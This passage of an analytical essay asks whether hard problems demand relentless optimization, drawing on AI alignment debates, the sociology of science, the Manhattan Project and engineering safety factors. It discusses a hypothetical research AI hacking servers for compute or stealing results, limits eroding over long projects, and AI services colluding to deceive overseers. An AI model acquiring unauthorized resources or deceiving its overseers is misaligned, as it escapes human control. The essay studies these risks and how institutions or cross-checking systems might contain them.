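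Nate Soares doubted that most important problems fit. If you asked an AI for a complete plan of biological research, he argued, the plan would have to cover every possible result of every experiment and how to rethink the theory after each one, which would make it impossibly large. The only practical plan is to run a reasoner and let it respond to what happens, so the reasoner itself has to be safe. In the thread under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, though, Soares added that cancer might be an exception, because he found it plausible that an enormous amount of fast trial and error could cure it.

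The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether it matters how rare good plans are. If one plan in a hundred is good, finding it takes about 7 bits of selection, and if one in ten billion is good, it takes about 33. He didn't see a fundamental difference, as long as you can tell good plans from bad ones. Oliver Habryka replied that if a person needs ten hours to judge each plan, judging a hundred million of them would take about 100,000 years. Steinhardt answered that you don't have to search until you find a perfect plan. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two clumsy attempts looked more like one. That works when people can recognize a partial success, as they often can with an experiment, but it helps less when a plan's harm appears only at the end.

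### Planning hard inside a project

A chemist may plan a synthesis twenty steps ahead and then cook dinner without considering whether it helps the synthesis. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss whether a very capable AI could likewise pursue a goal in one context and set it aside in another. MacDermott thinks that great ability requires being able to pursue goals well, but doesn't require one fixed goal that applies everywhere.

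MacDermott's example is an AI that carries out a six-month machine-learning project. It has to choose an objective, break it into parts, and test and revise ideas, but it could do all of that with the computers its operators gave it. It might be able to hack into a server for more processors or steal another group's results, "but not see any reason to". Gillen took this to mean a rule against hacking. He thought a system with such a rule could exist and stay stable, but that instilling the rule would be about as hard as instilling the right goal. MacDermott meant something looser. An AI that learns from human examples might combine familiar research tactics in new ways without considering theft, even if it knew how to steal.

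Gillen replied that research teaches the dangerous habit. Researchers constantly notice that something is missing, work out where to find it, and go get it. An AI that has practiced this in thousands of settings should do the same when it runs short of processors. He claimed that in any truly novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that were further from the AI's training than getting extra processors. MacDermott said he had no refutation. MacDermott later pointed out that what an AI knows can depend on how you ask. For example, a language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son. But patchy knowledge would slow down, not stop, an AI that has a general habit of looking for whatever it lacks.

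Gillen also expects boundaries to weaken over long projects. Suppose training has given an AI a research style that makes it overlook some good strategies. After six months of work and reading other people's papers, it might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and start practicing them. A limit on which resources it considers could weaken in the same way, because the limit would have to last through months of work on a nearly impossible problem while making that problem harder to solve.

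A reader of *Context-dependent consequentialism* hoped that an AI could plan well enough to be useful without re-examining its own values. He gave the example of an accountant who works for the Nazis for 40 years and only ever thinks about accounting. Gillen doubted that such an AI could solve hard problems, because solving them involves failing and rethinking your strategy. The reader conceded that his example was weak, but suggested blocking only the highest levels of reflection, so that the AI could still give up on a method or a whole approach without ever reconsidering the limits of its job.

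Human research often works this way. When an experiment fails, a biologist may suspect the reagent, then the procedure, then the hypothesis, but will probably never consider stealing from another laboratory. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, while continuing to teach at Princeton. So boundaries can hold throughout a very long project, although Wiles needed little that he didn't already have. The accountant shows a different weakness in the idea, because the narrow attention that kept him from seizing power also made him useful to people who had seized it.

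### What this view predicts about the history of science

If Ngo is right about evolution, great scientists should be fairly ordinary at gaining power. Some will be good at it, but their scientific talent shouldn't help them much. His account of chimps and humans also implies that discoveries depend heavily on what a scientist's society already knows. People with the same innate ability should achieve very little in a poor intellectual culture and a great deal in a rich one.

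The dispute between Gillen and MacDermott suggests another test. If long projects weaken boundaries, scientists should cut more corners in the tenth year of working on a problem than in the first, and behave worst on the hardest problems. If boundaries come from habit and setting, misconduct should depend much more on the laboratory and the field than on the difficulty of the problem.

Mowshowitz's question about whether it is easier to solve a problem directly or to gain power first applies to people too. Ngo's position depends on researchers having solved a good number of important problems with roughly the resources they already had. If understanding doesn't require large-scale ambition, people who only wanted to know how something worked should also have made a large share of the major discoveries, including some that later had enormous practical effects. It would count heavily against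 Ngo if nearly all of those discoveries had come from people pursuing a practical result they had chosen in advance.

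## The case that scientific institutions supply the restraint

Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about what a mind needs to do science, while a third view puts more weight on the institutions around it. Individual scientists may be as ambitious as any general or tycoon, but each has a small task, money and people are spread over competing projects, rivals attack the results, and someone else controls the funds. If this arrangement is what keeps scientists safe, a strongly driven AI might be safe too, provided people could build something similar around it.

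The accounts of this arrangement were written to explain why science discovers so much, not out of worry about dangerous scientists. Restraint comes into them mostly as a side effect.

### Small tasks without a master plan

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, asks how thousands of scientists coordinate when nobody is in charge. He compares them to people who have to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. The helpers speed up only when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever somebody places a piece, the rest can see what has become possible. If each took a share of the pieces home instead, hardly any of those pieces would fit together, and if each had a full set, the group would do little better than its best member. Scientists follow each other's progress by reading published results. Polanyi thinks that if they were isolated,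 each would soon run out of worthwhile problems.

In Polanyi's analogy of people assembling a jigsaw puzzle together, nobody has to plan the whole picture. The bits of optimization add up across all the helpers, but each person's task ends when their piece is in place. Polanyi explains this part of the restraint best, that scientists work on bounded tasks. Scientists also have a reason to choose problems of a manageable size, because they waste some of their ability on a problem that is too easy and all of it on one that is too hard.

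Polanyi's account of scientific authority suggests why a researcher obsessed with one problem can seldom take what others need for their work. This authority is "established between scientists, not above them". Other scientists decide who gets a university post, which papers appear in journals, and where grants go. Each can judge only a small area and the fields next to it, but these areas overlap, so common standards spread across the whole of science.

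Even eminent scientists are subject to this restraint. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a Fellow of the Royal Society, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up astonishing amounts of energy when they struck a metal wire. If he was right, this was far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't find a mistake, but they didn't believe the result or bother to repeat the experiment, and he thinks they missed nothing by ignoring it.

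Polanyi concluded that any central authority that tried to direct scientists would bring progress almost to a standstill. As evidence, he describes a 1945 attempt to have the Royal Society list neglected subjects for British universities to take up. He helped compile the chemistry list, thought it vague and trivial, and saw the universities ignore the whole exercise. This is weak evidence, since we can learn little about a director with a large budget from committees that could only make recommendations. Polanyi also deliberately set aside industrial and government laboratories, although a government project had built the atomic bomb. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings about outside influence seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate. Polanyi's account fits university research well, but many of the jobs people want advanced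 AI to do look more like the industrial and government projects he left out.

### Rivals after the same prize

Scientists who choose their own problems might all choose the same one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) illustrates this danger with phlogiston, the substance that most chemists in the 1770s believed was released by burning. He imagines that one day in 1787, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier raises the support for a rival theory from 49% to 51%. If every chemist followed the evidence perfectly, they would all switch to the rival theory, and nobody would be left to find out whether the phlogiston theory could recover. Kitcher argues that such a community is badly run, however rational its members are.

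He then describes chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds depends on how many people use it:

chance of success with n workers = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher works in symbols, but invented numbers can illustrate the result. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and p is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other. Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so we can add their chances of success.

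| How the chemists choose | Better method | Other method | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| The split that is best for the community | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Each chemist tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

The prize-seekers divide themselves well between the methods because everyone who uses the winning method has an equal chance of the prize. As more of them choose the same method, each one's chance falls, so some switch to the less promising one. They don't care about the community, but their choices give it nearly all of what it would gain from the ideal split.

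In Kitcher's model, scientists' own ambition keeps one approach from absorbing all the people and money. This can fail when a method needs a critical mass of workers, because a scientist who switches alone achieves nothing and everyone may stay where they are, although the head of a laboratory could fix this by moving a whole team. The model also leaves out most of the ways ambition goes wrong, such as faking a result or sabotaging another laboratory, because its chemists can only choose a method.

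### Why ambition goes into experiments

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that scientists have little to gain by cheating. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, describes four norms:

- universalism, which means judging a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it;
- "communism", in the sense that findings belong to everyone and scientists should publish them;
- disinterestedness, which means not bending the work to serve personal interests; and
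- organized skepticism, which means suspending judgment until the evidence and logic have been examined.

Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He attributed their disinterestedness to "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". Scientists may want knowledge, fame or the good of humanity, but fellow experts will test what they publish, so honesty is usually in their interest. Criticism by rivals thus restrains them, though it fails more often than Merton supposed.

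Common ownership of discoveries may also keep any one scientist from getting too far ahead. Scientists have to publish a discovery to get recognition for it, and publishing gives the discovery to their rivals. Merton noticed that patents work against common ownership by making technology private property, so this check is probably weaker in engineering than in pure science.

If restraint depends on institutions, the same people should behave differently when their situation changes. Merton gives an example from 1914, when ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto that led scientists on both sides of the war to accuse enemy colleagues of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Their characters had presumably not changed, but they now had to choose between the norms of science and loyalty to their countries.

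In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens reduces the system to what he calls the iron rule, which says that scientists must settle their arguments by empirical tests. These are observations with a possible outcome that one hypothesis can explain and its rival can't. Strevens calls the rule a "speech code" because it governs what scientists argue in official publications, whatever they think in private. His chapter *The Supremacy of Observation* describes William Whewell, a 19th-century scholar who believed that God had repeatedly created new species. Whewell thought theology could fill gaps in the history of life, but he insisted that geologists leave it out of their science.

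A rule this narrow can redirect a great deal of ambition. In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, Strevens describes how Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally raced each other for years to work out the structures of brain hormones. Schally estimated that he had to process tissue from 160,000 pigs to get less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. Both men won the Nobel Prize, and Strevens thinks a "lust for victory" set them apart from less successful competitors. Yudkowsky's view predicts this sort of persistence, but Schally could win only by producing data, so he directed his persistence toward processing pig brains.

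Strevens also helps explain how scientists can control each other's funds without blocking each other's work. Members of a funding board may hold opposing theories and hope for opposite results, but they can still agree that an experiment is worth doing. Some physicists who searched for the Higgs boson hoped to overturn the theory that predicted it.

The iron rule only restrains people who want other scientists to accept their claims. Someone who wants a weapon or a cure doesn't need the journals once it works. An AI trained to produce cures might be in the same position, so it would matter much more who controlled its laboratory and money.

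### Advanced AI as many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies much the same idea to machines. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task for a client, instead of one agent pursuing broad goals of its own. Together they could do anything a general agent could, because developing new services would be one of the services.

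His main example is engineering design. One system discusses with people what they want to build, and another turns the answer into technical specifications. Other systems generate, simulate and score possible designs. Rival systems criticize the proposals, and people choose among the results. Separate systems improve the design software. No component has the task of improving itself or steering the future of the world.

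Each part of the human arrangement has a counterpart here. Tasks are limited in scope and time, different systems do competing work, critics look for faults, and supplying resources is a separate task. A design system that needed more computers would have to get them from a separate supplier, much as a chemist has to apply for a grant.

Drexler also argues that stronger optimization isn't always more dangerous. Optimizing a machine for one task makes it worse at others, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, if developers score a translation system on both quality and how little computation it uses, any computation it uses for plotting will lower its score. This holds only if the objective is bounded and penalizes resource use and side effects. Drexler's argument gives developers a good reason to choose narrow objectives, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* warns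 that training might still leave the system with a different goal, and the penalties might then not restrain it.

He admits that the services could help bad actors, and that people could use them to build the kind of agent he wants to avoid. Services might also interact to produce agent-like behavior nobody intended. He thought self-directed general agents would add little practical value, but AI companies have since trained general-purpose models to act as agents on long projects. A company can still keep part of his design by giving such a model one job at a time, with no memory of its other jobs.

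### When one participant is far abler than the rest

The main objection is that these checks work because scientists are roughly equal in ability and need each other's cooperation. A referee can catch a subtle error only by understanding the paper. Merton himself observed that experts can more easily abuse their authority with laypeople, who often can't tell a genuine claim from a spurious one. In Kitcher's model, scientists competing for a prize spread out across methods because everyone using a successful method has the same chance of winning. In Polanyi's account, scientists stay in the community because they would run out of problems without it.

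Scientists would be laypeople compared with a machine far more capable than any human. The machine might not need their results, and it wouldn't need their grants if it could earn money. If its makers copied it many times, it could end up reviewing its own papers. Dividing the work among separate services might not help, because the services could cooperate to deceive their users. The history of science offers little reassurance, since the physicists who could safely ignore Lord Rayleigh knew nearly as much physics as he did.

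The best reply is that machines could check each other. Drexler argues that a conspiracy is fragile when it needs many members, their knowledge and goals differ, and a single defector can ruin it. Developers can create these conditions by asking several different systems for solutions, assigning others to find the flaws, telling each system only what its task requires, and erasing its memory afterward.

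Some people worry that superintelligent systems would deduce each other's existence and cooperate without communicating. Drexler answers that systems this clever would also deduce that some of the others were unlike them and had the job of exposing them, and so conclude that deception was too risky.

This reply removes the need for people to be as capable as the machines, but the machines still have to be roughly equal to each other, and they have to be different. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, which reviews models by Kitcher, Strevens and others, finds that many of the benefits of dividing scientific work come from differences among the people doing it. An AI company may be tempted to save money by using copies of one model as both researcher and reviewer, and those copies are likely to share blind spots. Drexler thinks that a well-prepared world with powerful AI security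 services could withstand a hostile superintelligent agent that came later, but his reply is much less help if that agent comes first.

People would also have to decide which machine to believe when one proposes something and another objects. They could often do this without being able to find the flaw themselves, since it is easier to confirm that a calculation is wrong, or that an experiment doesn't replicate, than to notice the problem. Deciding would be much harder if the machines disagreed about how a new technology would affect the world over the next twenty years.

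## What wartime and state megaprojects achieved, and how

Polanyi thought central direction would nearly halt science, but he left government projects out of his account. The Manhattan Project built atomic bombs in under three years, and the Apollo program landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. Both are standard examples of what a society can do when it pursues one goal with all its resources. If that description is accurate, they are good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the hardest problems require relentless pursuit of a result.

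### The size of the Manhattan Project

In late 1942 the American bomb existed only on paper. By June 1944 the project's contractors employed 125,310 people. The historian Alex Wellerstein takes this figure from a once-secret personnel report in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Allowing for turnover, he estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250. The project's leaders could get nearly anything they asked for, yet it cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

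Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, from the Brookings Institution, puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated uranium, and $390 million for Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most and cost $74 million, or about 4% of the total.

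Very few of the half million workers were trying to build a bomb, and most didn't know what they were making. At Hanford, an average of 20% of construction workers left each month, with three resigning for every one dismissed. Those who resigned gave reasons such as illness, another job, or bad working conditions. Yudkowsky's view implies that a great achievement will show persistence somewhere, and here the leaders and the organization did persist. The project didn't need its workers to persist because the contractors could replace them.

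### Several routes at once

A bomb needed material whose nuclei would split in a chain reaction, and physicists had two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, because its atoms are chemically like the others and only about 1% lighter. Plutonium is easier to separate, but it must first be made in a reactor, and in 1942 scientists knew almost nothing about it.

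*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes the Manhattan Project as a search by people who couldn't tell which methods would work. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, asked scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of perhaps 25% or 50%, but they told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

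James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the research, had already warned that choosing early among the five remaining production methods might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". So Groves pursued both uranium and plutonium, with two large plants at Oak Ridge that separated uranium in different ways. He had the factories designed and built while scientists were doing the basic research, and the engineers at Hanford gave their reactor spare capacity that it later needed. Los Alamos put most of its effort into a "gun" that would fire one piece of material into another. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and a smaller one studied the hydrogen bomb.

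By the summer of 1944 both main routes to a bomb were in trouble. Neither uranium plant was enriching its product enough, so the project lacked the uranium for the gun-type bomb it had designed. Then Los Alamos tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle, so the project had no design that could use its plutonium.

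J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was able to reorganize Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks because the backup group had already made important findings. He stopped work on the plutonium gun in a way that let his staff restart it within a month if the measurements turned out to be wrong. The laboratory settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it successfully on July 16 in the Trinity test.

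The uranium effort recovered partly through a method that the project's leaders had rejected. Philip Abelson, a physicist working separately for the Navy, had continued to develop thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using heat. The method couldn't enrich uranium enough by itself, but Oppenheimer suggested using it as a first step. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant. By April 1945 the best arrangement was to pass uranium through all three processes in turn. The thermal diffusion plant cost about $16 million, while each of the other two cost around half a billion. Central direction let Groves combine the methods quickly, but the cheapest was available only because Abelson, who worked outside his control, had kept developing it.

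Lenfle concludes that managers facing this much uncertainty should do more than try several methods at once and pick the best. They can also combine methods, add new ones, and move people between them. He cites a 1958 comparison by the economists Burton Klein and William Meckling between "Mr. Optimizer", who looks for the best design at the outset, and "Mr. Skeptic", who commits money in stages and changes course as he learns. Groves fits neither description well. He kept his options open but paid for full-scale plants long before he knew they would work.

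The project's leaders optimized much harder for speed than for anything else. Groves said time mattered more than money, and he accepted a crude gun design for uranium because it would probably work. Research on the hydrogen bomb, which was expected to be far more powerful, stayed small because the bomb couldn't be ready during the war. In Simon's terms, the leaders satisficed on the weapon, accepting one that was good enough, while maximizing the chance of having it soon.

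Los Alamos also kept part of Polanyi's republic of science. At a weekly colloquium, scientists heard how their work fitted with everyone else's, much as Polanyi's puzzle-solvers work in sight of each other. Groves thought the meetings were more useful for morale than for information. But Polanyi's warning about central direction does not hold here, because somebody had to see all the routes at once to move people and materials between them. Lenfle considers a central authority of this kind indispensable.

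### The arithmetic of parallel attempts

Running several methods at once can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. If there are *n* independent routes and each has a chance *p* of working, then

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of four routes has a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. That leaves about a 76% chance that at least one succeeds.

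| Routes | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points |

Each new route adds less than the one before. Economists at the RAND Corporation, which studied weapons development for the US Air Force in the 1950s, likewise found that the benefit of extra attempts fell rapidly after three or four.

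Soares argues that a plan able to succeed despite setbacks must be good at noticing and removing obstacles. Parallel routes provide some of the same reliability in a less worrying way, because a team that meets an obstacle can fail while another team succeeds. They also require very little selection, since keeping the best of four equally promising routes amounts to 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. However, someone still has to design each route, which takes far more bits.

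The calculation also assumes that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the whole idea is impossible, and that if it is possible, each route has a 60% chance of working. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but four routes now give only a 49% chance of success, and no number of routes can raise it above 50%. The plutonium gun and the implosion bomb had this weakness, since both would have been useless if the reactors had failed.

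Real projects can also depart from the formula because their managers don't know all the factors that matter. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* simulates such projects and finds that as they become more complex, the best number of parallel trials may fall, because each trial reveals less about what will work in the end. Changing course may then be worth more than adding another parallel trial, as it was at Los Alamos in 1944.

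### Apollo and the wider research effort

Apollo was larger and had a clearer goal. Kennedy had asked for a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s. At its peak in the middle of that decade, NASA, the US space agency, took more than 4% of the federal budget, and about 400,000 people worked on the program, most of them for contractors. Unlike Groves, NASA made its main choice of route on paper, deciding in 1962 to send a small lander down from a ship orbiting the Moon.

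The hurry contributed to the deaths of three astronauts in January 1967, when a fire broke out in their cabin during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen and a great deal of flammable material, and its hatch opened inward, so they couldn't get out in time. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and launched no crew for about 20 months, yet it still met Kennedy's deadline. It was able to stop and correct a danger despite heavy pressure to finish, but it did so only after the deaths.

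Most American wartime research was less concentrated than either project. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded work on radar, medicine and many other subjects through more than 2,200 contracts. It spent about $7.4 billion in recent dollars, roughly a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost. Gross and Sampat observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to repeat the wartime success often cite the Manhattan Project rather than OSRD.

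The National Bureau of Economic Research summarizes the two economists' findings on what happened after the war in *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). By 1970, American patenting in the technologies the office had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. In the American counties where the money was most concentrated, patenting rose during the war, fell when it ended, and then began a long rise. Counties with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60% to 65% more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

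These benefits were largely side effects of trying to win a war, so nobody had to spend decades pursuing them. But the later growth seems to have come mainly in counties that already had many patents in the same fields, so the money probably strengthened existing centers more than it created new ones. The comparison with Britain and France is also imperfect, because the war did them far more damage.

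### What famous successes leave out

The Manhattan Project began with a discovery by scientists who were not looking for a weapon. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, were trying to identify the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons. They expected heavy elements but found barium, which is much lighter. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Scientists in a crash program to build an atomic bomb in 1935 would not have known what to study, however much money they had.

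Groves thus inherited a problem that physicists already understood in principle. Scientists did not understand cancer that well in January 1971, when President Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort against it that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and some supporters hoped for a cure within a few years. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because detection and treatment have improved. The program paid for useful research but achieved nothing comparable to the Moon landing.

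Energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s was another disappointment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* notes that people generally regard it as less successful than the other two. Lack of money may be one reason. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports that Manhattan and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US economic output in their peak years, while energy research never took more than 0.1%. Researchers quoted in the article also point out that a bomb or a Moon rocket had a single customer, the government. A new energy source succeeds only if many people and companies choose to use it.

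Judging crash programs by the Manhattan Project and Apollo is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from successes while overlooking failures. Suppose governments launch crash programs on 20 hard problems and leave another 80 to ordinary research, and each approach solves a quarter of its problems. The crash programs solve 5 and ordinary research solves 20. If people remember the 5 successes and forget the 15 expensive failures, crash programs will seem to work every time, even though their success rate was the same as ordinary research's.

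Even a complete list of projects wouldn't show how effective crash programs are, because governments don't choose problems at random. They may favor problems that already look close to a solution, which would make crash programs seem more effective than they are, or start crash programs in desperation, which would make them seem less effective. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, add that some of the successes of the 1940s and 1950s may be hard to repeat with the same methods, because huge projects then served national priorities and managers had fewer competing interests to satisfy.

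### After Germany's surrender

The United States hurried to build the bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building a bomb. The American work continued anyway, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A few scientists objected, and one, Joseph Rotblat, had already left the project.

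The project's spending fell by only a little more than a third over the summer of 1945, from $69 million in May, the highest monthly figure that year, to $43 million in August. It rose again to $59 million in October, two months after Japan had stopped fighting, though some of that was probably for work the Army had ordered earlier. The historian Stan Norris gives these figures, which come from an official history, in a comment under Wellerstein's article.

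Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for building the atomic bomb, but the United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders thought the bomb might end that war. Nobody had made the Manhattan Project conditional on a German threat, so work continued.

Both megaprojects shrank when politicians stopped giving them clear support. The Manhattan Project's workforce shrank after the war while Congress argued over who should control atomic energy, then began to grow again in late 1946. NASA wanted to keep landing on the Moon, but its budget was falling, and it canceled three planned landings before making its last one in December 1972. This fits the view that restraint comes from institutions, since the people who wanted to continue did not control the money.

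### Whether the bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The heat might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the reaction spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton.

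Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the physicists compared the energy each newly heated region of air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release a fast helium nucleus, which shares its energy with the particles around it, including electrons. The electrons give off some of that energy as X-rays, which pass through the air and escape instead of heating the next region.

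Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, made the first estimates and found it extremely unlikely that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists at the laboratory then calculated during the war what would happen in air more than a hundred times as hot as a fission bomb would make it. Even at that temperature, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of about 60.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the test. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very easily, and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce them. The report nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.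 Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that they fuse less readily than the report had assumed.

The journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, traces part of the more dramatic popular version of the story to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the chance of disaster was slightly less than one in three million. Some later accounts say three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. The 1946 report doesn't support either number, because it compares energy gains with losses and never gives a probability. Enrico Fermi did offer bets before the test on whether the air would catch fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve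 the tension.

Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If he said this and meant it, at least one leader had a limit on the risk he would accept, even to win the war. But the calculations showed a comfortable margin of safety and delayed the project very little, so nobody found out whether its leaders would have stopped if the margin had been narrow.

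## Safety margins and good-enough design in engineering

Engineers often settle for a design that is good enough, as Groves did with the uranium bomb. They decide what a bridge or a reactor has to do, find a design that does it, and add spare capacity in case their calculations are wrong. If people can reach very hard goals this way, hard goals don't always require a maximizer.

### Why designers stop searching

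Herbert Simon gave two main reasons why designers satisfice. Searching takes time and money, and nobody hands a designer a complete list of alternatives.

In *Organizations* (1958), Simon and James March contrast looking for the sharpest needle in a haystack with looking for one sharp enough to sew with. Finding the sharpest means searching the whole haystack, but if you only want to sew, you can stop at the first needle that is sharp enough, and the size of the haystack hardly matters. If one design in 100 is good enough, a designer who tries them at random will need about 100 attempts on average, whether there are a thousand possible designs or a trillion.

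Herbert Simon wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that designers have to create their alternatives before they can compare them. Nobody in 1942 could have ranked all the possible designs for a plutonium reactor, because nobody had drawn more than a few.

Designers can usually estimate whether their current design will work more easily than they can estimate how much better the undiscovered designs are likely to be. Some economists would say that a designer who stops when more searching isn't worth the effort is still maximizing, once that effort is counted. But to do that properly, the designer would have to know how much improvement further searching is likely to bring, which is the harder estimate.

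Finding a design that is just "good enough" can still take a lot of optimization. If a design has to pass ten independent tests, and one candidate in 100 passes each test, then one in 10²⁰ passes them all. Even a designer who takes the first candidate that passes needs about 66 bits of optimization to find it.

Bostrom worried that satisficing allows a plan to meet a standard by going far beyond it. Engineers mostly avoid this because they work to several standards at once. A bridge has to carry the traffic, but it also has to fit the site and the budget, and a bridge ten times stronger than necessary would cost too much. This works only for limits that somebody has set, so a machine with limits on strength, cost and time could still cause a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

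### How much spare strength is enough

The factor of safety is the usual measure of spare strength:

factor of safety = average strength ÷ average load

Engineers often calculate safety factors from the largest expected load instead of the average. On that basis, airliner structures need a factor of 1.5, while passenger elevator ropes have factors between about 8 and 12.

The factor alone doesn't tell you how likely a failure is, because loads and strengths both vary. The reliability index takes this into account:

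reliability index = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(strength spread² + load spread²)

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from the mean. Suppose a beam carries an average load of 100 with a spread of 15, and the spread of its strength is 10% of its mean strength. Suppose also that strength and load vary independently and follow bell curves. With a safety factor of 1.5, the mean strength is 150 and its spread is 15. The index is the difference between mean strength and mean load, divided by the spread of that difference. Here it is 50 ÷ √(225 + 225), or about 2.4, which gives the beam about a 1% chance of failing. With a factor of 2, the mean strength is 200 and its spread is 20, so the index is 100 ÷ √(400 + 225), or 4, and the chance of failure is about 3 in 100,000.

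| Factor of safety | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1.25 | 1.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 1 in 110 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2.5 | 5.1 | 1 in 7 million |

Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 takes a third more strength and makes failure nearly 300 times less likely, so engineers can get a very safe beam without looking for the strongest one. They also have a good reason to stop adding strength, since by the last row of the table the beam is far more likely to fail from a misread drawing than from being too weak. The AI whose goal was at least one pink car would keep adding strength anyway, because each addition still makes failure slightly less likely.

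The small failure chances in the table depend heavily on the assumptions. If the spread of the load is 30 instead of 15, a safety factor of 2 gives a failure chance of about 0.3%, nearly 90 times higher. Real loads may also reach extremes more often than a bell curve predicts.

### The spare tubes at Hanford

Engineers can calculate a margin against variation they have measured. At Hanford, a margin protected a reactor from something nobody had measured.

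The B Reactor made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. It was a 1,200-ton block of graphite. The Department of Energy (2020) counts 2,004 aluminum tubes running through it, which held uranium and cooling water. A uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei, but the graphite, water and aluminum absorb some of them. The reactor had few neutrons to spare. Dale Babcock, a chemist at Du Pont, which built the reactor, puts the surplus at about 2% in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*.

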